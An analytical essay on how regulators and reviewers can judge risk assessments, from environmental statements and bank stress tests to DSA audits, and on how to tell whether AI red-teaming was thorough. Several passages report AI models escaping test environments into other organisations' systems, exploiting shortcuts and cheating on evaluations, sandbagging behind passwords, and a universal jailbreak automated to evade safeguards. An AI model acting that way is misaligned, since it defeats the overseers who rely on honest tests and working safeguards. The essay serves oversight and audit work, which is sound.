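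This correlation is suggestive but not very strong evidence, since logging in a national forest may attract determined opponents however carefully the Forest Service studies it. The time a statement takes to prepare is also different from its length. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), and an agency could spend those years on fieldwork or on padding.

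Commissie mer's *Position paper milieuomnibus* (2026) argues that the time pressure in a proposed EU regulation would cause delays later, because courts would annul decisions based on hurried reports. Commissie mer has an interest in thorough reviews, but people could check its prediction in a few years.

Lawsuits probably led agencies both to investigate better and to pad their statements more. A page limit cuts only the padding that agencies can't move to an appendix, and it may cut some useful analysis too. Lee and colleagues' criterion is more sensible because it measures whether the information is sufficient for the decision.

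### Did better statements lead to better decisions?

Assessments led to some changes in projects, but the most direct evidence does not show that better statements led to more. The share of satisfactory statements in the eight European countries rose from 50% to 71%, but Barker and Wood found no apparent trend in how many changes authorities and developers made to their projects, or in how significant those changes were.

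The improvement may still have been useful. An engineer who expects an assessment may move a road away from a marsh before the statement is written, and researchers who count later modifications would miss that. A better statement could also justify leaving a good project alone. Still, if better statements changed more projects, researchers should have seen some sign of it.

Other evidence is more favourable but relies mainly on what officials say. In a sample of 108 American statements, agencies modified their mitigation plans in 45 cases and credited public comments every time. In a 2012 survey for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, 63% of interviewees said that the assessment had influenced the final decision. Officials have some incentive to credit public comments and their own assessments, and neither figure shows whether the changes helped the environment. Cashmore et al. (2004) reviewed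 the research and concluded that environmental assessment seemed to have achieved less so far than it could in theory.

Sometimes a critical review arrives when officials believe they no longer have a choice. DutchNews.nl's *Wadden Sea gas plan lacks proper environmental impact research* (2021) reports that the Dutch commission found "essential information" missing from the study of a proposed gas field. Three months earlier, the minister had said that little could be done to stop the company extracting the gas. A reviewer of AI models would be in a similar position if the assessment arrived after the developer had signed contracts to supply the model.

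### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Courts, commissions and reviewers using checklists all judge an impact statement before anyone knows whether its forecasts are right. Researchers can also wait until the project is finished and compare the forecasts with what happened. Paul Culhane and colleagues did this for American statements in the 1980s, and Ralf Buckley did it for Australian ones a few years later. Both found that many forecasts were too vague to test.

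To check a statement's forecasts, a researcher lists them all, keeps those that refer to something measurable, and compares them with measurements taken after construction. A sound meter can test the forecast that "average daytime noise at the school will be 55 to 60 decibels in the first year", but almost nothing could disprove the forecast that "noise near the school may increase slightly".

Checking a statement's forecasts against what happened is often difficult. Often nobody took the measurements, or the project owner took them and has an interest in the result. The builders may have changed the design after approval, so the forecast describes a project that was never built. A forecast can also turn out wrong because someone acted on it, as when a warning about noise leads the authority to require a wall. An overall accuracy rate therefore covers only the forecasts that were specific,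 monitored and still relevant, and these may not be typical of the rest.

Dutch authorities arrange some of this checking in advance. Independent audit committees report on the monitoring of salt and gas extraction under the Wadden Sea, and in 2025 they judged the monitoring programmes and the results for 2024. A company's forecasts are therefore still checked after it has permission to drill.

### Predictions that an AI developer could be scored on

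AI developers should put predictions in their risk assessments that others can later score. Each prediction needs a definite event, a deadline, a probability and someone other than the developer to decide whether the event happened. The hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions concluded that its model fell "well short of expert level", which is hard to test. It could instead have made two predictions before release:

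- There is a 90% chance that an outside team, working with refusals switched off and ordinary software tools, will get a score below 60% on the same questions within a month.
- There is an 80% chance that nobody will demonstrate, within three months, a method that gets past the refusals on most of those questions.

The first prediction would soon have looked doubtful, because the model had already been right on 63% of the questions it answered. A developer who had to write down "90%" might also have looked at the refusals before publishing.

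Weather forecasters have long judged such predictions by their Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gave an event a 90% probability would score 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. A 50% prediction scores 0.25 either way.

A developer gets its best expected score on this measure by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating either confidence or caution makes the expected score worse.

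A single failed prediction is weak evidence of overconfidence, since events with a 10% chance do happen. If a developer makes 20 unrelated predictions with 90% confidence in each, about two should fail. Six or more failures would suggest overconfidence, because that many would occur only about 1% of the time if the 90% figure were right. A reviewer could collect 20 predictions over a few releases.

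Developers could improve their scores by predicting only easy things, so the reviewer should choose some of the questions. The reviewer could also ask outside forecasters to answer the same questions using only public information. If the outsiders do as well as the developer, the developer's months of private testing have added little to its ability to predict its model's behavior. If publishing a prediction would help an attacker, the developer could give it privately to the reviewer and publish only the score.

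The choice of event also matters, because a developer can control some of the outcomes it predicts. For example, it could predict how many accounts it would ban for suspicious biology questions, then ban that number. Results from outside testers are harder for the developer to influence.

Scoring cannot show whether an estimate of a very rare catastrophe was right. But the argument behind such an estimate usually depends on more ordinary claims, such as that novices will fail at a particular laboratory step or that filters will stop most attempts. Those claims can turn out to be wrong within months, early enough to change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

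## When have regulators rejected a risk assessment as inadequate?

American judges now mostly defer to the agency that wrote an environmental impact statement, but authorities in some other fields have rejected risk assessments because they were poor. The clearest cases involve banks, a British police force and online platforms.

### Banks with enough capital that failed anyway

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began testing every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Each bank also ran its own stress test and submitted a capital plan, which included what it wanted to pay its shareholders. The Fed could object to a plan if the bank's capital would fall below a required minimum in the imagined recession. Even when a bank had plenty of capital, the Fed could make a qualitative objection if the bank's assumptions, analysis or methods were "not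 reasonable or appropriate".

In March 2014 the Fed objected on qualitative grounds to the capital plans of Citigroup and the American arms of HSBC, RBS and Santander. Citigroup's capital had stayed above the minimum in the Fed's own calculations, but supervisors found that the bank could not reliably project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that its recession scenarios did not stress all its activities. Citigroup therefore could not raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five, or buy back $6.4 billion of its shares. Santander's American arm failed on qualitative grounds three years in a row.

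The Fed could show that Citigroup's method was weak, but not that its forecast was wrong, because the recession was hypothetical. Its supervisors examined the banks' models and records, ran their own loss models on data from all the banks, and compared how different banks handled the same task. A poor method is easy to spot when thirty banks have to forecast losses in the same recession. An AI regulator would have far fewer developers to compare, and each might test for a different danger.

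Banks complained that they couldn't tell in advance what would count as a failure, and the Fed's public explanation of an objection was often only a paragraph long. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Fed for disclosing too little about how it reached these decisions. The Fed had issued detailed guidance in December 2015, but a bank could follow it closely and still not know how supervisors would weigh one bad model against an otherwise careful process.

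The Fed exempted smaller and simpler banks from the qualitative objection in 2017 and dropped it for most of the others in 2019, because it judged that capital planning had improved. Its supervisors continued to judge the quality of that planning, but in confidential examinations with no public pass or fail, so a bank that planned poorly had less to fear from its shareholders. The opacity of the qualitative objection was a fault, but the Fed could have published fuller reasons and kept the objection.

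### The police force that had not checked for bias

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London rejected a risk assessment by South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of cameras that compared faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the force to assess the risks to people's rights in advance and to set out measures to address them.

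The lower court had held that judges should reject an assessment that was clearly lacking or started from a demonstrably false position, but should not replace a reasonable one with their own. It accepted the force's assessment, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because the force had assumed that its rules for using the cameras adequately protected privacy. The appeal judges found that those rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Because the force had missed this problem, it had not assessed the resulting risk or proposed a remedy.

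The judges could find that fault by legal reasoning, without deciding how accurate the cameras were. They took a similar approach to bias. A separate equality law required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software might make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. The judges understood why, but held that the force still had this duty. The force lost on this point because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, although the judges had no clear evidence that it was.

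The court declared the use of the cameras unlawful but did not fine the force, which later resumed using the technology under revised rules.

### Auditors who declined to judge

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must "diligently" identify and assess systemic risks, including illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections, according to the European Ombudsman. They must also hire and pay an independent auditor to check, at least once a year, whether they complied with the act. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the rule reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

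Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. Albert (2025) reviewed all nineteen in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the opinions on risk assessment were mostly favourable. The auditors had generally checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. Platforms must make an extra assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on risk, for example, and at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. But they did not name a feature that should already have prompted an assessment, which they could have done only by deciding what "critical" meant.

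Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found the same reluctance in the criteria that auditors used. For Facebook, the audit firm EY copied the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. Meta defined a user who "frequently" posts illegal content as one with seven violations in a year, and the penalty at that point was a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but could not find anywhere that EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Illinois's auditors could be in a similar position, because AI developers there also define many of the standards they have to meet.

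Auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main risk duties. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA, was already investigating these platforms, and the auditors argued that it might have contrary evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act, and EY, one of the auditors, reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. An auditor's opinion covers only the evidence the auditor has seen, so the possibility of other evidence is a poor reason to withhold one. Withholding it also left the public without an opinion on some of the platforms that most needed one.

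FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the exception. The Commission was investigating X too, but FTI still gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced its risks. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommendation algorithms, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have assessed its data risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment. X had also treated its policy of showing some borderline posts to fewer people, instead of removing them, purely as a safeguard. FTI argued that leaving the posts up might create risk as well, and that X should have assessed both effects.

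X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, partly because the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The DSA does not stop a platform from changing auditors, but audit firms could conclude from X's switch that criticising a platform risks losing it as a client.

Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that the share of negative audit opinions, counting each duty separately, fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second. All three work for KPMG, which audits some of the platforms. They call the change a measurable improvement in compliance, but the share would also fall if auditors had become more lenient. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD,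 found no substantive progress in how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate.

### Temu

The Commission was much less cautious in May 2026, when it fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess its risks diligently. The decision did not depend on whether Temu had written an assessment, since Temu had submitted one for 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), that assessment had three faults:

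- Temu relied on general information about online shopping and not on evidence about its own marketplace.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its recommendation algorithms, and its payments to influencers who promote products, could spread illegal goods.

To show the second fault, the Commission hired an independent testing organisation to shop on Temu as an ordinary customer. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also reported high rates of illegal products in the same categories.

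The tests covered only selected types of product, so they don't give a failure rate for everything on Temu. They also don't prove that Temu should have known about these particular chargers in 2024. The first fault helps to show that it should have, because Temu had not used existing public reports and tests of its products. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that European consumer groups had filed complaints against the company in May 2024. Temu called the fine disproportionate and told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems.

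The Commission imposed the fine almost 19 months after opening the case. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct the faults. Temu promised an analysis specific to its marketplace and "reliable metrics" to show whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the half-year to 30 November, so the first evidence of whether the fine improved its assessments is due in early 2027.

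On 17 November the Commission also made a preliminary finding that Temu's safeguards (product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers) are ineffective, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) adds that Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. If the Commission confirms this, it will have shown that part of Temu's assessment was correct but did not change what the company did. Temu can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

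In two preliminary findings, the European Commission judged Meta's risk assessments inadequate. In April 2026 it called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta's terms bar these children from Instagram and Facebook, but studies from across the EU indicated that roughly 10–12% of them were using the platforms (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July the Commission found that Meta had not considered features such as autoplay and infinite scroll when it assessed the risk of compulsive use, and had disregarded available information on how long minors spend on the platforms at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta can contest both findings.

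### Missing documents in Britain and New York

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will come across illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, tells them to assess 17 kinds of illegal content separately and to support their conclusions with evidence. It began requesting the first assessments in spring 2025. The word "sufficient" lets Ofcom judge an assessment's quality, but proving that an assessment is inadequate is much harder than proving that a platform refused to answer. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the online forum 4chan £20,000, with further daily penalties, for ignoring requests for its assessment and for information about its revenue.

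A missing update is also fairly easy to prove. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom wanted to find out, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. It could largely settle that by comparing the dates of the assessment and the change, although it would still have to judge whether the change was significant.

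New York City's bias audit requirement for hiring software has achieved little because officials barely check whether the audits even exist. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

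Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, and the students found 18. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

The city's consumer protection department found even less, identifying one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, reported that a backcheck, a repeat review by a second party, had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. This showed that the small number of recorded violations reflected the department's checking more than the employers' compliance. The department also relied largely on complaints,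 but rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, let alone whether anyone audited it.

### The faults that authorities can prove

| Fault in the assessment | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The company could not or would not produce it | 4chan; X's assessment of its data risks | A request for the document |
| It omitted something the company had to consider | Temu's use of influencers; autoplay on Instagram | Comparison with the law and the product |
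| Outside evidence contradicted it | Illegal goods on Temu; under-13s on Instagram | Test purchases, official data and research |
| It started from a false assumption | South Wales Police's rules for its cameras | Legal analysis |
| Its methods could not support its forecasts | Citigroup | Inspection inside the bank and comparison with other banks |

The findings about Instagram are still preliminary. Among these authorities, only the Fed regularly judged companies' forecasting methods, and it had unusually good access to the companies and their data. The others mostly proved faults that a careful outsider could explain to a judge without settling a scientific dispute. None of these cases established that a company had set its limit for acceptable risk too high. It would be much harder to challenge a company that uses relevant evidence and covers every topic but then accepts too much risk.

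An AI regulator could do the equivalent of the test purchases by having its own specialists rerun a developer's test. If the hypothetical developer's model scored 70% on the 200 laboratory questions with refusals switched off, the result would contradict the developer's reassuring conclusion about as directly as the faulty chargers contradicted Temu's. The regulator could then show that the assessment was unsound without knowing the probability of an attack, which the test would not reveal.

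Omissions will be harder to prove in risk assessments of AI models than in those of shopping platforms. Anyone can see that Temu recommends products, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that an unreleased model can reach the internet from its test environment. Regulators will depend on their power to demand documents and on incidents that reveal omissions.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

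Incidents of that kind have brought the EU close to its first major case about an AI developer's risk assessment. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents during testing that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's yearly revenue.

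Before the Commission can judge the quality of a risk assessment, it may have to establish that the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing this in October. Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would mean little if the act exempted everything before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission is considering this reading.

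The companies could also object to the timing. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties themselves had applied for a year by then.

If the Commission gets past these objections, the break-ins alone won't prove that either assessment was poor. A developer can carefully estimate a 1% chance of an escape, take sensible precautions and still be unlucky. The Commission would need to see what each company wrote before the tests: whether it had considered that a model might get out, what evidence it had that the barriers would hold, and what it did about earlier warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU code of practice, so the Commission can compare those documents with the companies' own promises.

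If an assessment never mentioned escape, the Commission could point to the same kind of omission it proved against Temu. An assessment that discussed escape at length and rated it unlikely would be harder to challenge. The Commission would have to show that the developer's evidence could not support that rating, as the Fed did with Citigroup, and it would have only two or three similar companies for comparison.

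## How can a reviewer tell whether red-teaming was thorough?

Developers often rate a danger as unlikely because testers tried to bring it about and failed. The hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions hired contractors who spent two weeks on red-teaming and found nothing alarming. The model may have had no serious weakness, or the contractors may have missed one, and their report would probably read the same in both cases.

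When red-teaming finds no weakness, that is strong evidence that the model has none only if the testers would probably have found one. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a weakness. If the testers would have found it 90% of the time, their failure to find anything lowers that chance to 9%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. A reviewer can estimate this detection rate roughly from the testers' records, and measure it more directly by planting faults for them to find.

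### A loosely used term

The US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues' *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security specialists later adopted the term, followed by AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer and colleagues point out that this definition did not specify who should take part besides the developers, what resources they should have or how they should report their findings.

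Feffer and colleagues compared public accounts of six exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and early versions of Anthropic's Claude. The testers included hand-picked experts, paid crowdworkers, visitors to a live event and language models. Crowdworkers had little time and tended to keep attacking where success came easily, so they may have left harder subjects untested. One developer released all 38,961 attacks from its exercise, but for half of the exercises nobody published any examples of the harmful behaviour. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

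*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own tests, acknowledges many open questions about how to conduct red-teaming and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether it works.

Newer guidance covers red-teaming less well than other kinds of test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice for each stage of a test, from design to documentation, aimed at producing results that are correct for the conditions tested, hold outside them and can be reproduced by others. But its most specific suggestions concern benchmark tests and experiments that measure how much a model helps people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes red-teaming. It was written for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members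 include the United States, Britain and the EU. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) does cover attacks on safeguards, although OpenAI has an obvious stake in how outsiders test its models.

### What the records should show

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for people planning a red-teaming exercise, and most of them are just as useful afterwards. Combined with the newer guidance, they suggest that a reviewer should ask for these records:

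| Record | What should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Hours, dates and computing budget | Testing stopped while the attacks were still improving |
| Testers' backgrounds | Nobody had the skills of the attacker the developer is worried about |
| Model version and active safeguards | The developer released something different |
| Testers' access | Real attackers could do things that the testers could not |
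| Prompts, tools and settings, including discarded ones | The testers tried only one approach |
| Full logs | The developer kept only a summary or selected examples |
| Failed attempts | Many repeated the same idea or failed for technical reasons |
| Instructions and contract | They ruled out the most dangerous subjects |

Red-teaming can underestimate a model's abilities if the model is given too few tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of one success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5,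 each success costs an attacker $250 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The testers' skills should match the attacker's. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. Similarly, a red team of ten good programmers may not notice that an answer about growing a virus would save a trained biologist six months.

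The International Network warns that even the right version of a model can perform worse than it should because of a faulty set-up or a provider's cost-saving changes, and advises testers to compare some early results with published ones. Access matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them. Testers who only type prompts will miss what an attacker could do by retraining such a model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one family's developer had followed all four of the testing practices it proposes. Most had followed none.

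The logs help a reviewer tell whether successes and failures were real. OpenAI describes a METR test that at first suggested GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

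A failed run can make a model look less capable than it is. The model may have misunderstood the instructions, or a scoring program may have rejected a correct answer because of its format. The International Network therefore tells testers to read the transcripts of failed runs especially. Nobody can read all the logs of a large test, and Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. A reviewer could read a random sample and question the testers about it.

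Limits on what testers may try are easy to overlook because they don't show up in the results. If the contract barred testers from working on biology, the logs will contain no successful biological attacks. The reviewer should read the testers' instructions and ask who set the limits and why.

Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently than they would in ordinary use, which weakens all of this evidence.

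Close scrutiny could also make red-teaming worse. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about known weaknesses. Testers who expect a regulator to read every note may write fewer notes. This is a good reason for reviewers to judge a developer by how hard its testers looked and how it responded to what they found, and not to count a long list of flaws against it.

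### When every attack fails

If no attack succeeds, a reviewer can calculate how high the success rate could still be. If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attacks, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

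A 1% success rate per attack may not be low enough, because an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row.

A few failed attempts are very weak evidence that a model can't do a task. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%).

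Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a zero, with GPT-6 Astra solving none of the "Elite" hacking challenges despite a 39% success rate on the "Hard" ones. To decide how reassuring this is, a reader needs to know how many Elite challenges there were and how often the model tried each. The labels may also be a poor guide to what the model finds difficult, since its success rate was higher on Hard challenges than on "Medium" ones (30%).

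Human attackers rarely satisfy the assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule, because they often try many variations of a few ideas. If 300 attempts came from ten ideas, and all the variations of an idea would succeed or fail together, they count as only ten attempts. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 1%.

Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first, and they can reuse any method that works. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards for the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI, the experts then used its coding tool Codex to build software that kept applying the pattern throughout a long conversation, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. A reviewer therefore couldn't use the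 number of attempts that failed before the discovery to judge what an attacker could do after it.

The 3/*n* rule therefore works best for attacks that a program draws at random from a large, defined collection, and the result applies only to that collection. For skilled human testers, a more informative measure is how many hours they took to find their first working method, or how long they searched without finding one. OpenAI reasonably argues that the effort should match the attacker in question. A safeguard that takes a team of experts a month to defeat may still stop nearly all amateurs.

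### Comparing two teams

A reviewer can estimate how many flaws a model has if two teams test it separately. The method is similar to the way ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team has then found a quarter of the first team's 20. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 15 ÷ ¼ = 60 in total. The two teams found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. In general, the estimated total is the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the number both teams found.

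This calculation assumes that the teams worked independently, that all the flaws were equally easy to find and that the developer fixed nothing between the two tests. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. That is often unclear for AI models, since ten phrasings that get past a filter could count as ten flaws or as one.

Unequal difficulty is a particularly serious problem because it makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team should find about 20 flaws, with five or six in common, so the formula gives a total of about 73, when the true total is 220. Crowdworkers who keep returning to the easiest subjects, as in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, would cause this error. Teams that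 divide the subjects between them beforehand make the estimate too high, because they will have few findings in common even if they have found nearly everything.

An overlap of five flaws is also too small for a precise estimate. With three flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. A reviewer shouldn't put 60 in a verdict, but could reasonably use it to reject a developer's claim that testing was nearly complete.

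### Planting faults

Software engineers have been planting errors in programs since the 1970s to see how many their testers find. An AI developer could test red-teamers the same way, by switching off a filter for one subject or training a copy of the model to give dangerous help whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The testers must not know which faults are planted, and the altered copy must never reach customers.

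Suppose testers find 7 of 10 seeded faults and 28 real ones. Their detection rate is 70%, so there were probably about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 real faults, of which 12 remain. But ten seeded faults give only a rough measure of that rate. Finding 7 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so between about 2 and 52 real faults could remain.

The method also assumes that seeded faults are as hard to find as real ones. Seeded faults are often easier to find, because people can only plant kinds of fault that someone has already thought of. In that case, testers find a smaller share of the real faults than of the seeded ones, and more real faults remain than the method estimates.

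Seeded faults are most useful when testers find nothing else. If the hypothetical developer's contractors had found nine of ten seeded faults and no real ones, the reviewer would have good reason to believe the model had few faults of that kind. If they had found only one of the ten, the reviewer could conclude very little from two weeks without an alarming result.

### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers have tested auditors by planting subtler faults than a missing filter. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high marks from the automated graders used in AI training, even when its users would not want that. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth was the only team that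 could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data.

The three successes are encouraging, but the exercise used only one model, which was faulty, so it could not show how often auditors would call a sound model faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added sound models for this reason. "Sandbagging" means concealing a model's true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no such fault but could have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

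A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify which of the five models were sandbagging and classified one correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It then classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

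Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability on that kind of question. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. This wouldn't matter for many reviews, because the reviewer mainly wants to know what the model can do at its best.

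These results may understate how well auditors can find faults. The first team deliberately trained the faults in and tried to hide them, and accidental faults may be easier to notice. Taylor and colleagues also give no general detection rate, because there was only one team of searchers. Still, the searchers missed one of two sandbagging models even in a trial round where the first team had made only a token effort to fool them.

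False alarms like theirs also affect the calculation with seeded faults. If 7 of the 28 unseeded faults are false alarms, the estimated number remaining falls from 12 to 9 (21 ÷ 0.7 = 30, minus the 21 found). A reviewer should confirm a sample of the reported flaws before using any of these formulas.

### An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A reviewer with enough skill and access can also attack the model independently and compare the results with the developer's rating. The AI Security Institute published an example on 1 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated its new model GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks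 against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

The institute's test bears on the second of these. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks. A model that succeeds in such a network may only be good at finding the kinds of weakness that test designers think of. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Zero Energy had no planted route.

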